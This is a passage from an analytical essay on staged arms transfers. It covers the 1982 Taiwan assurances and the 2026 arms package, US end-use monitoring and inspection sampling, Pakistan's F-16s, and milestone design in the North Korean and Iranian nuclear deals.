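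That phrase let Beijing say that Taiwan was an internal affair and that it had accepted no condition, while Washington could say that its pledge depended on peace. On the day of the communiqué, Reagan told his secretaries of state and defence in *Arms Sales to Taiwan* (1982) that American willingness to reduce sales was "conditioned absolutely" on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution. He added that the quantity and quality of the arms must depend entirely on the threat from China, and that the United States would maintain Taiwan's defence capability relative to China's.

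These conditions are separate. China could meet the first by remaining peaceful and still fail the second by modernising its forces. As China grew richer, the United States could not follow both texts, because preserving the ratio would require sending Taiwan more or better arms, and it had publicly promised to keep its sales below a ceiling and reduce them.

Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, had received the third set of promises a month earlier. The cable of 10 July containing them is one of two published by the American Institute in Taiwan, which serves as an unofficial embassy. Under Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger instructed the institute's director, James Lilley, to tell Chiang what Washington had refused Beijing. It had not agreed to:

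- set a date for ending arms sales;
- consult Beijing before making them;
- act as a mediator;
- revise the Taiwan Relations Act;
- take a position on sovereignty over Taiwan.

The sixth assurance was that the United States would never press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing.

Lilley was also to say that Washington would watch China's military production and deployment rather than rely on Beijing's word, and would share what it learned. A significant move towards hostility would "invalidate any understanding" about future sales. He was to explain that the proposed ceiling was higher than the level of the previous eighteen months.

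Eagleburger also gave Taiwan something it could check. The administration would notify Congress before the end of August that it was extending joint production of F-5E fighters, and the first 23 of 66 F-104G fighters from West Germany were due for transfer. When Beijing asked Washington to delay the F-5E notification, Secretary of State George Shultz advised against it, according to papers in the Reagan Library's *Chinese Communique, August 1982* (1982). A delay would have given Chiang good reason to doubt the six promises too.

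Each audience therefore heard a different account:

| Audience | On future arms sales | On China's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, in the communiqué | A ceiling, then a gradual reduction | The United States "understands and appreciates" China's peaceful policy |
| Chiang, through Lilley | No end date, and supplies according to Taiwan's defence needs | Greater hostility would cancel the understanding |
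| The American public, in Reagan's statement | Sales continue under the Taiwan Relations Act | Reagan has the "full expectation" that China will remain peaceful |
| Shultz and the defence secretary, in Reagan's memorandum | Reductions only on two conditions | Peace is an absolute condition, and Taiwan must keep its relative strength |

White House talking points made stronger claims than any of these texts, describing China's peaceful policy as "enshrined" in the agreement and crediting American negotiators with a "miracle". Taiwan's foreign ministry, however, accused Washington of mistaking China's false peaceful intention for a sincere one.

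Taiwan asked to publish the assurances to maintain confidence at home. Shultz agreed on 17 August, but supplied altered wording and told Lilley that there should "of course be no linkage to President Reagan". Taipei could say only that it had learned of the American position through appropriate channels. Assistant Secretary John Holdridge gave the Senate a version of the same points that day. The substance was therefore public almost immediately, but the exact words and Reagan's authority, which Taiwan would have needed to hold a later president to the promise, stayed secret.

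### Opening the files

Beijing accuses the United States of breaking the communiqué by failing to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. The best-known example is the sale of 150 F-16 fighters that George H. W. Bush approved in 1992. Washington answers that the communiqué assumed China would act peacefully, and that Chinese military intimidation has put that assumption in doubt. The United States made this argument for decades without publishing Reagan's memorandum, the clearest evidence for it.

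The first Trump administration declassified the memorandum in 2019 and the two cables in 2020. Assistant Secretary of State David Stilwell presented this as a way to support Taiwan against Chinese pressure. The documents showed that Reagan had attached his conditions in 1982 and that later officials had not invented them as an excuse. They could not show that Beijing had accepted the conditions, because one government cannot add conditions to a joint text through a secret internal note.

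Publication also ended a dispute in Congress. From 2005, members introduced resolutions claiming that one assurance was a promise never to formally recognise Chinese sovereignty over Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2020) compares the three versions from 1982 and finds no such promise. Reagan had assured Taiwan only that the United States had not agreed to take a position on the question. The correct wording suits neither Beijing, which insists that Taiwan belongs to China, nor Taiwan, which calls itself a sovereign state.

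The comparison also exposed an ambiguity in the verb tenses. Five of the July assurances concern what the United States had not agreed to, and only one concerns what it would do. By August, Shultz had also turned the refusal to mediate into a promise about the future. Holdridge told the senators that the communiqué "should not be read to imply" an agreement to consult Beijing. Read literally, most of the assurances describe a negotiation that ended in 1982. Stilwell said in 2020 that they "endure today", which is a statement of policy that another administration can change.

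Congress has tried to make the Six Assurances last. By 2020 it had mentioned them in four laws. Two only express the "sense of Congress" that the assurances are a cornerstone of relations with Taiwan, while the other two make it American policy to act on commitments to Taiwan consistently with them. None of the four laws sets a deadline for approving an arms sale or a penalty for discussing one with Beijing.

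### The $14 billion package

The assurances came under strain again in 2026. Trump had approved $11 billion in arms for Taiwan in December 2025, the largest sale to the island until then. A second package, worth about $14 billion, includes Patriot missiles, an automated command system and air defence radar. After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, Trump said he was undecided about approving it. CNA's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election* quotes him as calling the package a good "bargaining chip" that he was holding in "abeyance".

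A week after the summit, Taiwan's government said Washington had not told it of any delay (Blanchard and Lee, 2026, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*). In August Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in the House, said he expected Trump to send the package to Congress soon and that ties with Beijing would not affect arms sales (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress*). Trump did not send it, and in September, before Xi visited Washington, four Republicans urged the administration to release it along with other stalled aid.

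Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's foreign ministry announced that Trump had repeated that Washington does not support Taiwanese independence. The White House had not issued its own account when Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* appeared, so Taiwan had to judge a private conversation about its future from China's summary. "Does not support" is the long-standing American wording, but Beijing has wanted the stronger "opposes".

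On 4 December, with the $14 billion arms package for Taiwan still on hold, a reporter asked Trump when he would decide on it. He said only that there would be a decision, according to the Taiwanese news outlet UDN's *140億美元對台軍售 川普：會做出決定*. Taiwanese officials and analysts had suggested that approval might slip into 2027 and that Washington might split the package into smaller sales. UDN also reports that the Congressional Research Service had listed the hold as an oversight issue for the Congress that opens in January 2027. One option the research service suggested was to require the administration to report to Congress whenever it withholds or delays arms that a partner has already bought.

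Whether Trump may discuss the package with Beijing depends on which text one applies. Taiwan's published version of the second assurance is that the United States "has not agreed to consult with the PRC on arms sales". A defender of Trump can say that he may listen to Xi, or even argue with him, without agreeing to consult him. The assurance also describes the American position in 1982, and no law forbids Trump from discussing the package with Xi. Delaying the package does not amount to refusing it, and Taiwan's defence minister said in September that American policy on arms sales had not changed.

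His remark is weak evidence, since Taiwan depends on Trump's goodwill and so has strong reason not to accuse him of breaking a promise. The opposing argument is that the assurance was meant to deny Beijing a say in what Taiwan receives. If Xi can delay a sale by offering something in trade, he has a say, whether or not anyone calls it consultation.

Reagan's memorandum and the Taiwan Relations Act provide a stronger case than the Six Assurances against using the arms as a bargaining chip. Reagan wrote that the quantity and quality of the arms should depend "entirely" on the threat from China. The act requires the President and Congress to decide what Taiwan gets "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan". A president who withheld air defences to get a better trade deal would be applying a different test. Merely talking to Xi does not break the literal wording of the Six Assurances,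 but trading the package for an unrelated concession would contradict the memorandum and be hard to reconcile with the act. If Xi offered to withdraw forces facing Taiwan, a smaller package could satisfy both the memorandum and the act.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these is happening. NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump* reports that Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said Washington had "many factors" to consider, including the war in the Middle East. Patriot missiles may be scarce for reasons unrelated to Xi. An assurance that restricts a president's motives is almost impossible to enforce when he can give several reasons for the same delay.

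### What a private assurance has to settle

The parties first need to know whether the promise binds only the leader who makes it or also his successors. Bhutto's assurances were largely about his own intentions, and the army overthrew him in July 1977. Reagan called the link between arms sales and peace "a permanent imperative", but a president cannot bind his successors with a memorandum. The governments can each keep a signed copy and brief a few senior legislators, as Holdridge did in a secret session before the communiqué. They can also agree that a new leader must confirm the promise within a set period, such as ninety days. If he declines, the other side at least learns this before taking its next step.

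An assurance should also cover a fixed period. Saying that a government "has not agreed" to something covers only the past, and no government can guarantee that it "will never" do something. In a staged release, the natural period is one stage. For example, a supplier might promise the rival that it will send the recipient no bombers before the next review, then either renew the promise or openly let it lapse.

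The other side has to be able to recognise a breach. Kennedy's promise about the missiles in Turkey meets this requirement, but Bhutto's promise to be "reasonable" does not. For Taiwan, a usable assurance might be that the President will send an agreed package to Congress within 180 days or explain to Taipei in writing why he has not. He would not have to approve the sale, but both governments would know on day 181 whether he had kept his word.

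Finally, the parties should agree who may disclose the assurance, to whom and in what words. If the supplier wants to use it to calm the rival, the recipient should approve the version the rival will hear and avoid contradicting it in public. The parties should also agree that the injured party may publish the signed text after a breach. Taiwan had the substance of its assurances in 1982 but could not attribute them to Reagan, and Washington took 38 years to release the cables.

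## Checking what happens to delivered arms

After a delivery, a supplier may need to check four claims: the item is where it should be, the recipient uses it only as agreed, nobody has copied it or passed it on, and the recipient has taken the step it promised in return. Evidence for one claim is often little help in checking the others. An inspector can confirm that every missile is in storage without learning whether an engineer took one apart earlier to copy it.

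| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The item is where it should be | Serial-number inventories, site visits, satellite images of large items | The recipient can move an item between visits and bring it back |
| The recipient uses it only as agreed | Flight and firing records, weapon fragments, news reports, intelligence | The agreement may not define the permitted uses |
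| Nobody has copied it or passed it on | Seals, inspection for tampering, inventories, intelligence | Copying a design leaves nothing missing from the store |
| The recipient has taken its reciprocal step | Satellite images, observers on the spot, intelligence | The recipient may do only part of it, or reverse it later |

Satellites can photograph aircraft, ships and tanks in the open, but not night-vision goggles stored indoors. They can also help confirm a troop withdrawal. If Congress had offered Turkey aircraft in return for withdrawing soldiers from Cyprus, satellite images might have shown camps emptying, but observers at the ports would have had to count the soldiers.

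A seal is a numbered cable or label that a person has to break to open a container. One American official told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, that he always checked the seals on missile containers and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken (GAO, *U.S. Arms Transfers*, 2025). Intelligence can provide evidence about all four claims. But a supplier often can't show it to the recipient without exposing the source, so it is more useful for deciding where to inspect than for proving a breach.

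### Blue Lantern

The State Department checks commercial sales through a programme called Blue Lantern. The Code of Federal Regulations' *End-use monitoring* makes every licensed export of defence goods, technical data and services subject to it, but the department carries out only a few hundred checks a year. A typical check has four steps:

1. A manufacturer applies for an export licence and names the foreign buyer and any middlemen.
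2. The department compares the names with a watch list of about 295,000 entities. A match may lead to a check.
3. American embassy staff find out whether the foreign company exists, whether it ordered the goods and whether it can store them securely. They may do this before the department grants the licence, between licence and shipment, or after delivery.
4. The department closes the case as favourable or unfavourable. After an unfavourable result it may refuse the application, remove the company from the licence, add it to the watch list or refer the case to its compliance office.

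The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg has summarised the programme's results for fiscal 2025. The department began more than 390 checks in 82 countries, up from 292 the year before, and closed more than 350. It judged 27 per cent of the closed cases unfavourable, compared with more than a third in fiscal 2024. The most common reason was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In 20 cases, staff could not confirm that the company had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that the company existed.

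The share of all American exports that are diverted is probably lower than 27 per cent, because the department chooses many cases that look suspicious. A company that refuses to answer questions may be hiding a diversion, or may just object to being questioned. The regional figures are even less reliable. The unfavourable rate in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7 to 50 per cent, but the region accounted for only about 16 of the checks begun that year.

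### Golden Sentry

The Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) monitors government-to-government transfers, including grants, under a programme called Golden Sentry. DSCA's *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of its manual, sets out the procedure:

1. The recipient agrees to use the item only for its intended purpose, to protect it about as well as the United States would, to get American consent before passing it on, and to let American officials observe how it is used.
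2. Before delivering a sensitive item, the American armed service responsible for it normally certifies the recipient's storage site and sends DSCA the serial numbers.
3. After delivery, American officers at the embassy make routine checks at least once a quarter, often while visiting a base for other reasons.
4. For items under enhanced monitoring, they also assess the security of the site and count the items by serial number every year. The recipient has to report any missiles it fires or loses.
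5. DSCA teams visit selected countries to check both the embassy's work and the recipient's compliance. They grade each from "outstanding" to "unsatisfactory", and the embassy has 90 days to report what it has done about any problems.
6. If DSCA suspects a violation, its director can order a special inspection of named items at named places by a fixed date.
7. When the recipient wants to scrap an item, it needs American permission, and embassy officers verify the disposal.

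Enhanced monitoring covers items whose loss would do unusual harm. DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* revised the criteria under a presidential order. They now focus on items that contain critical American technology or built-in encryption, and on items that thieves or terrorists could easily carry off, such as shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles.

A routine check can be as light as looking at one American-supplied item, which is enough to meet the quarterly minimum. On one visit that GAO's auditors joined, officers saw some helicopters under maintenance and afterwards filled in a form. Such visits sometimes reveal a problem. In another country, an officer noticed markings on vehicles which suggested that the recipient had given them to a unit Washington had not approved.

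### What the auditors found

In February 2025, the US Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) had 158 incidents in its database that may have violated transfer agreements. The Government Accountability Office found that recipients had reported 15 of these and that 12 had been discovered through news or social media. DSCA's own compliance visits had uncovered four, and intelligence had uncovered two. Embassy staff had detected many of the others.

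The State Department must investigate these incidents and tell Congress about certain violations. It had reported three since 2019, and could not show that it had assessed most of the rest. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 were more than three years old. In April 2022 the department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The database contained the missile's serial number, but the responsible official told GAO that he had not investigated. GAO also looked closely at incidents involving 12 recipients and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to them during the investigations.

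Embassy officers have reasons not to report what they find. Officers in four countries said that if a storage door had the wrong lock, they might get the recipient to replace it before telling Washington. This fixes the lock but makes the recipient's official record look better than it should. A Pentagon official said that some officers might not report badly secured night-vision devices for fear of harming relations with the recipient. The State Department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, which included clearer rules on what to report and how to investigate it.

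The war in Ukraine tested the system on a large scale. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that, as of June 2023, serial-number inventories were overdue for more than $1 billion of the roughly $1.7 billion in enhanced-monitoring items sent there, or 59 per cent by value. The United States had too few staff in Kyiv, and they could not safely visit units at the front. The inspector general did not examine whether anyone had stolen or diverted the weapons, so the figure is not an estimate of losses.

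DSCA had already changed its rules in 2022 to let a recipient in a war zone count the items itself and report the results. DSCA accepts records from approved barcode scanners, and now requires American officials to count every enhanced-monitoring item by serial number before it enters the war zone. In November 2023 it authorised other American personnel to make this first count on the embassy's behalf. The Intercept (2025) reports that later Pentagon reviews found marked improvement as the United States added staff and expanded its checks. Some of the improvement may depend on the recipient's own counts, which are weaker evidence than an American visit because the recipient is reporting on itself. DSCA's database marks items counted by the recipient as "Observed by Partner Nation", so officials can distinguish them from items Americans counted.

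### Counting a sample

A supplier that lacks the staff to count everything can count a random sample. Suppose it has delivered 1,000 missiles and 20 are missing. Inspectors draw 100 serial numbers at random and ask to see those missiles. They will discover the loss unless all 20 missing missiles are among the 900 they did not choose. The chance that the first missing missile is among those 900 is 900/1,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 899/999, and so on:

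900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 881/981 ≈ 0.12

The inspectors therefore have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one missing missile. If only five are missing, the same calculation has five terms and gives 0.59, so the chance falls to about 41 per cent. To get back to 88 per cent, the inspectors would have to check about 345 missiles.

They could instead draw a new sample of 100 every year. If the same five missiles stayed missing, the chance of discovering within four years that at least one was gone would again be about 88 per cent. But a supplier releasing one stage a year might have delivered three more stages by then.

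The calculation assumes that every missile is equally likely to be in the sample. If the recipient chooses which 100 to show, it will choose from the 980 it still has, and the inspectors will have no chance of discovering the loss. Partial control over the sample can help the recipient almost as much. If the inspectors choose at random but the recipient may excuse up to five of the chosen missiles by saying that they are away on operations, the chance of discovering the loss falls from 88 to about 1 per cent, because a random sample contains two missing missiles on average and rarely more than five.

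The US Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) has a category, "Not Available Due To Security Concerns", for items in areas too dangerous to inspect. Embassy officers need DSCA's permission to use it and must document the danger. Without these controls, a recipient with something to hide could use danger as an excuse to avoid inspection. If inspectors cannot see an item, they should keep it on their list and ask again to see it when the danger has passed.

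Ninety days before a visit, DSCA's compliance teams also tell the embassy which items they have selected, and the embassy confirms access to them with the recipient 15 days before. That is enough time for the recipient to bring back a missile it has lent to an unapproved unit, though not one it has sold or taken apart. Inspectors who want to catch temporary diversion should wait until they arrive to choose which serial numbers to check.

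### Pakistan's F-16s

The United States attached unusually strict security terms to the F-16 fighters it sold Pakistan in 2006. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combat Aircraft Sales to South Asia*, the Bush administration proposed in June to sell 36 new aircraft for about $3 billion, as part of a package that could reach $5.1 billion with older aircraft, upgrades and weapons. The service's *Pakistan-U.S. Relations* notes that many members of the House International Relations Committee warned at a hearing in July that Pakistan might pass the technology to China, which was also supplying and helping to build Pakistani aircraft.

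John Hillen, an assistant secretary of state, tried to reassure them at the hearing, published as the House Committee on International Relations' *Proposed Sale of F–16 Aircraft and Weapons Systems to Pakistan* (2006). The main terms of the security plan were these:

- Pakistan would keep the F-16s at bases approved by the United States, apart from its Chinese-built aircraft.
- Only Pakistani personnel whom Washington had approved could work on the aircraft and their weapons, and nobody could have access alone.
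- The aircraft, weapons and related equipment would undergo an inventory every six months.
- Pakistan would need American permission to fly the F-16s outside its own airspace or use them in exercises with other countries.

Pakistan resisted some of the security terms. In a reply available on the New Zealand news site Scoop, its government agreed to protect the aircraft, missiles and technical data, but said parts of the terms were its own responsibility. It also wanted an immediate refund for undelivered goods if the United States stopped deliveries. The United States had blocked an earlier F-16 order in 1990 after Pakistan had paid for many of the aircraft.

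The United States and Pakistan signed the F-16 deal on 30 September, after settling their differences over airspace and the sharing of technology, according to Dawn's *Differences over F-16 deal resolved* (2006). Pakistan bought 18 new F-16s with an option for 18 more, and arranged to modernise 34 older ones. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Pakistan Seal Combat Aircraft Deal* notes that Pakistan also bought AIM-120C missiles (AMRAAMs), which can hit aircraft the pilot can't see.

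The United States also stationed a Technical Security Team of American contractors in Pakistan to monitor the F-16s. When the second Trump administration froze foreign aid, it exempted $397 million for this monitoring, according to Quwa's *US Unfreezes Aid for Monitoring Pakistan's F-16s*.

Even these arrangements did not keep the aircraft at the approved bases. In February 2019 India bombed a militant camp at Balakot in Pakistan, and the Pakistan Air Force struck back the next day. That August, Under Secretary of State Andrea Thompson complained to the head of the air force that Pakistan had moved F-16s to bases Washington had not authorised. DT Next's *US reprimanded Pakistan for misusing F-16s*, which relays an American news report, quotes her as calling this "inconsistent" with the sale agreement. She also complained that Pakistan had not let American officials assess the security of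 its bases for four years. According to Singh (2019), in *USA Reprimands Pakistan for Misusing F-16 Fighter Aircraft*, Pakistan had also moved AMRAAM missiles to the unapproved bases and operated them from there.

GAO later reported that the State Department had confirmed a security violation by a partner that operated American fighters from unapproved bases. GAO did not name the partner, but the description fits Pakistan. The Express Tribune reports that the United States has since offered Pakistan a $686 million upgrade that would keep its F-16s flying until 2040. Pakistan will therefore need American parts for years, which gives Washington some leverage over access to the bases.

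### Why use is harder to verify than location

Thompson's letter was about where the F-16s had been, whereas India complained that Pakistan had used them against it. As evidence, India displayed pieces of an AMRAAM, a missile that only the F-16 could fire among Pakistan's aircraft. Pakistan told the Americans that it had moved the F-16s for national defence. Since American law does not define "legitimate self-defense", even a complete record of the flights would not have settled whether Pakistan had broken the rules.

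India also claimed to have shot down an F-16, a claim inspectors could test by counting. In April 2019 Foreign Policy reported that American officials had counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing, though the Pentagon said it did not know of any such investigation. Inspectors can discover a missing aircraft at their next count, but a flight is over in an hour or two, and officials then have to reconstruct what happened from radar tracks, wreckage and the accounts of the two air forces.

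Golden Sentry is much better at tracking where weapons are than how they are used. In 2022 GAO found that the programme's checks were not designed to detect unauthorised use of American weapons. In September 2024 the Pentagon was still arranging a study of the problem.

A supplier can make limits on the use of arms easier to check by basing some of them on location. For example, it might require that bombers be kept at two named bases and not cross a line on the map. American officials could then find a violation without deciding whether a particular mission was defensive. But the terms have to be precise. In one case GAO examined, DSCA reported that a recipient might be using an aircraft for an unauthorised purpose, but the State Department concluded there was no violation because the sale agreement had not clearly limited the aircraft's use.

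### When inspections reveal too much

A recipient may refuse access even if it is keeping its promises. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in a 2020 article, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, that inspections can reveal both whether a state is complying and how to attack it. An inspector who counts missiles also learns where they are, how soldiers guard them and perhaps how they work. An arms control agreement therefore needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but not enough to endanger the inspected state. Sometimes no level of transparency meets both requirements. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

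The sampling example shows how a recipient's need for secrecy can prevent a deal. Suppose a recipient could gain 4 by secretly selling five of its 1,000 missiles, but would lose 10 if inspectors discovered the sale. The sale is unattractive only if the chance of discovery is at least 40 per cent. Inspecting a random sample of 100 missiles is just enough, with a 41 per cent chance. But if the recipient refuses to show more than 50 because it believes that would reveal too much about its defences, the chance falls to about 23 per cent. The supplier will not accept that, so there is no deal, even if the recipient never intended to sell anything.

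Coe and Vaynman wrote about rivals who limit their own arms, but a similar problem arises when a supplier arms one of two rivals. The American team in Pakistan knows a great deal about bases that India would want to attack in a war. Pakistan has to trust the United States, which also has close military ties with India, not to share that knowledge. The danger is more direct if the supplier is itself the rival.

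One remedy is managed access, in which the host may hide things that do not bear on compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, allows it during challenge inspections, the short-notice visits that one member can demand of another. The host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and switch off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals the treaty covers. Nuclear inspectors use similar methods. However, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so these rules have had little testing in a real dispute.

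Managed access could let a dishonest host cover up evidence. The convention addresses this partly by requiring the host to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is innocent. The host may also ask the inspectors to visit only a certain number of buildings, but the inspectors choose which ones.

If the missiles' location is secret, the recipient could bring them to the inspectors. The inspectors would draw 100 serial numbers, and the recipient would have 48 hours to deliver those missiles to an agreed depot. The inspectors would not learn where the missiles were normally kept, but they also would not see how well the recipient stored them. Within 48 hours, the recipient might be able to get back a missile it had lent to a nearby unit, but it could not produce one it had sold.

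## Linking each stage to verified performance, and stopping

An inspector's report is of little use unless the parties have agreed, in written milestones, what follows from it. A complete milestone specifies an act, a verifier, a deadline, the release that the act triggers, and what happens if someone disputes the finding.

### Writing a milestone

The act that triggers each release has to be something an outsider can see. "Reducing tension on the border" is too vague, but removing every tank from a zone marked on a map is clear. The parties should choose the verifier before the stage begins, because afterwards each will prefer one it expects to take its side. They need a deadline for the verifier's report as well as for the act, or a slow inspection could hold up the release indefinitely. The supplier should also commit to deliver within a fixed time of a favourable report, so that it can't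 demand more after the recipient has performed.

Suppose the recipient must remove its tanks from the zone by 30 June. Observers from a named neutral country, who may visit any site in the zone at a day's notice, report by 15 July. If they confirm the withdrawal, the supplier ships ten aircraft by 15 August. If they find that a tenth of the tanks are still in the zone, the supplier ships nine and gives the recipient thirty days to finish. If either side disputes the report, a second team checks within thirty days. Meanwhile, the supplier holds the ten aircraft but keeps sending parts for those it has already delivered.

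The second team matters because observers make mistakes. If they wrongly report a failure 5 per cent of the time, an honest recipient has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of ten) of getting through ten stages without a false accusation. If one false report could end the deal, the recipient would have good reason to doubt that it would receive the last aircraft. If the supplier ends the deal only when a second, independent team with the same error rate agrees, the chance of wrongly ending it falls to 0.25 per cent per stage, or about 2.5 per cent over all ten.

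But requiring a second team to confirm a violation also helps a recipient that cheats. If each team independently has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real violation, the chance that both detect it is only 64 per cent. A sensible compromise is to pause the release after one adverse report and end it only after two.

### The Agreed Framework of 1994

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for about five bombs. On 21 October North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, North Korea would freeze its existing reactors and those it was building, in exchange for two new ones of a type less suited to making bombs. KEDO, an international consortium led by the United States, South Korea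 and Japan, would build them. Until they were ready, the United States would supply fuel oil, eventually 500,000 tons a year.

The deal put the most urgent act first. North Korea would stop producing plutonium at once and leave the fuel rods in storage, monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. It did not yet have to account for plutonium it might have separated earlier. Under the text reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework*, that obligation came due when a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete but before the delivery of "key nuclear components". Before those components arrived, North Korea had to comply fully with its safeguards agreement and let the IAEA take whatever steps it needed to check the country's first declaration. The fuel rods had to leave North Korea by the time the first new reactor was finished,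 according to a fact sheet kept by the Federation of American Scientists (1996).

It made sense to require inspections before delivering key components. Without those components, KEDO would have built an expensive concrete shell that could not produce electricity or plutonium. Critics objected that the inspections would come too late. Six months into the deal, the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Agreement* pointed out that inspections of North Korea's past work might be five years away. The delay was a real drawback, but the past work had produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs at most, and the frozen reactors could have made much more.

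Both sides then fell behind:

| Due | Act | What happened | Late side |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1994 | North Korea freezes its reactors | Inspectors confirmed the freeze that month | Neither |
| January 1995 | First fuel oil arrives | Delivered | Neither |
| January 1995 | Both sides reduce barriers to trade | Washington made small changes, and larger ones only in 2000 | United States |
| April 1995 | Contract for the new reactors | Signed in December, after North Korea had objected to a South Korean design | Mainly North Korea |
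| Every year | 500,000 tons of oil | Often late, because KEDO was short of money | United States and its partners |
| 2003 | New reactors completed | Builders poured the first concrete for the reactor buildings in August 2002 | KEDO, by at least five years |
| Before key components | Full safeguards compliance | Not yet due when the deal collapsed | Disputed |

Part of the oil problem was that Washington had made the deal as an executive agreement. The Clinton administration could sign it without a vote in Congress, but the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* stresses that carrying it out depended on Congress. The Republicans who won control of Congress two weeks after the signing disliked the deal and were slow to pay for the oil. North Korea added to the reactor delays by landing commandos in South Korea from a submarine in 1996.

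The most instructive dispute was over the safeguards milestone. The IAEA expected to need three or four years to check North Korea's past activities, so the Bush administration wanted the work to start immediately and be finished by the time the key components were ready. North Korea answered that it had no obligation until a significant portion of the project was complete. Both positions were defensible, because the negotiators had specified when compliance had to be complete but not when inspections had to begin.

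In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang with evidence that they had a secret programme to enrich uranium, a different route to a bomb. The Americans reported that the officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied making any such admission. KEDO suspended its oil deliveries from December. North Korea then ended the freeze, removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb.

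American officials blamed North Korean cheating. The Framework did not mention enrichment by name, but it committed North Korea to carry out a 1992 agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. Soon after the signing, three senior officials, including the negotiator Robert Gallucci, had told Congress that secret nuclear work would end American obligations, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). North Korea replied that the United States had already failed to deliver. Its defenders could add that the United States had promised assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. But in January 2002 a secret Pentagon review listed North Korea among the countries the United States should be ready to use nuclear weapons against, according to *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. Other critics think that the Bush administration had wanted to leave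 the deal anyway and overstated what it knew. American intelligence officials did become less certain in 2007 about how far the enrichment programme had progressed.

In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern hall of about 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. This makes it hard to argue that the programme was invented, though it doesn't show how advanced it was in 2002. North Korea also seems to have started buying centrifuge technology from Pakistan in the late 1990s, before Bush took office. The oil was already arriving late by then, so the purchases could have been part of a plan to cheat from the start or a hedge against a supplier that might not deliver.

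The harm done by stopping the oil is clearer than the motive for cheating. North Korea had kept its plutonium freeze for eight years in return for the oil, and Washington cut it off to punish a separate uranium programme. North Korea then extracted the plutonium from the 8,000 rods. If each programme had had its own milestone, the United States could have kept supplying oil in return for the freeze while withholding the reactor components, although Congress might well have refused to fund the oil.

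### Iran's dated schedule

Iran's nuclear deal of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, had a more precise calendar. Iran made it with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which set these dates:

| Date | What had to happen first | What was released |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2016 | The IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps | Most nuclear-related sanctions |
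| 18 October 2020 | Five years had passed | UN restrictions on conventional arms |
| 18 October 2023 | Eight years had passed | UN restrictions on missile-related goods |
| 18 October 2025 | Ten years had passed | The rest of the resolution, including the power to restore sanctions |

Only the January 2016 release depended fully on a milestone. Iran first cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. Inspectors confirmed all this, and sanctions relief followed the same day. The arms and missile restrictions could have ended sooner if the IAEA had concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, but otherwise they expired after a set time, whatever Iran did.

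This became a problem in 2020. The arms restrictions were due to end that October, even though Iran had begun exceeding the deal's nuclear limits in July 2019. President Trump had left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within those limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) notes that the arms restrictions were not directly connected to the nuclear programme and were part of a broader American effort to press Iran into compliance. A supplier that wants the end of an arms embargo to reward good conduct should make that conduct a condition of the milestone. Iran, however, would have objected that the United States had broken the bargain first.

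In August 2020 the United States asked the Security Council to extend the arms restrictions, but only the Dominican Republic voted with it. The United States then tried to restore all the sanctions under the resolution's snapback procedure. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution still gave it a "fixed right" to do so after it had left the deal. Nearly every other Council member disagreed, and the arms restrictions ended on schedule.

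### How snapback worked

A permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto a resolution imposing sanctions, and Russia or China would probably have done so to protect Iran. The negotiators therefore arranged for the Council to vote on whether to continue sanctions relief. If it failed to adopt that resolution, the old sanctions would return.

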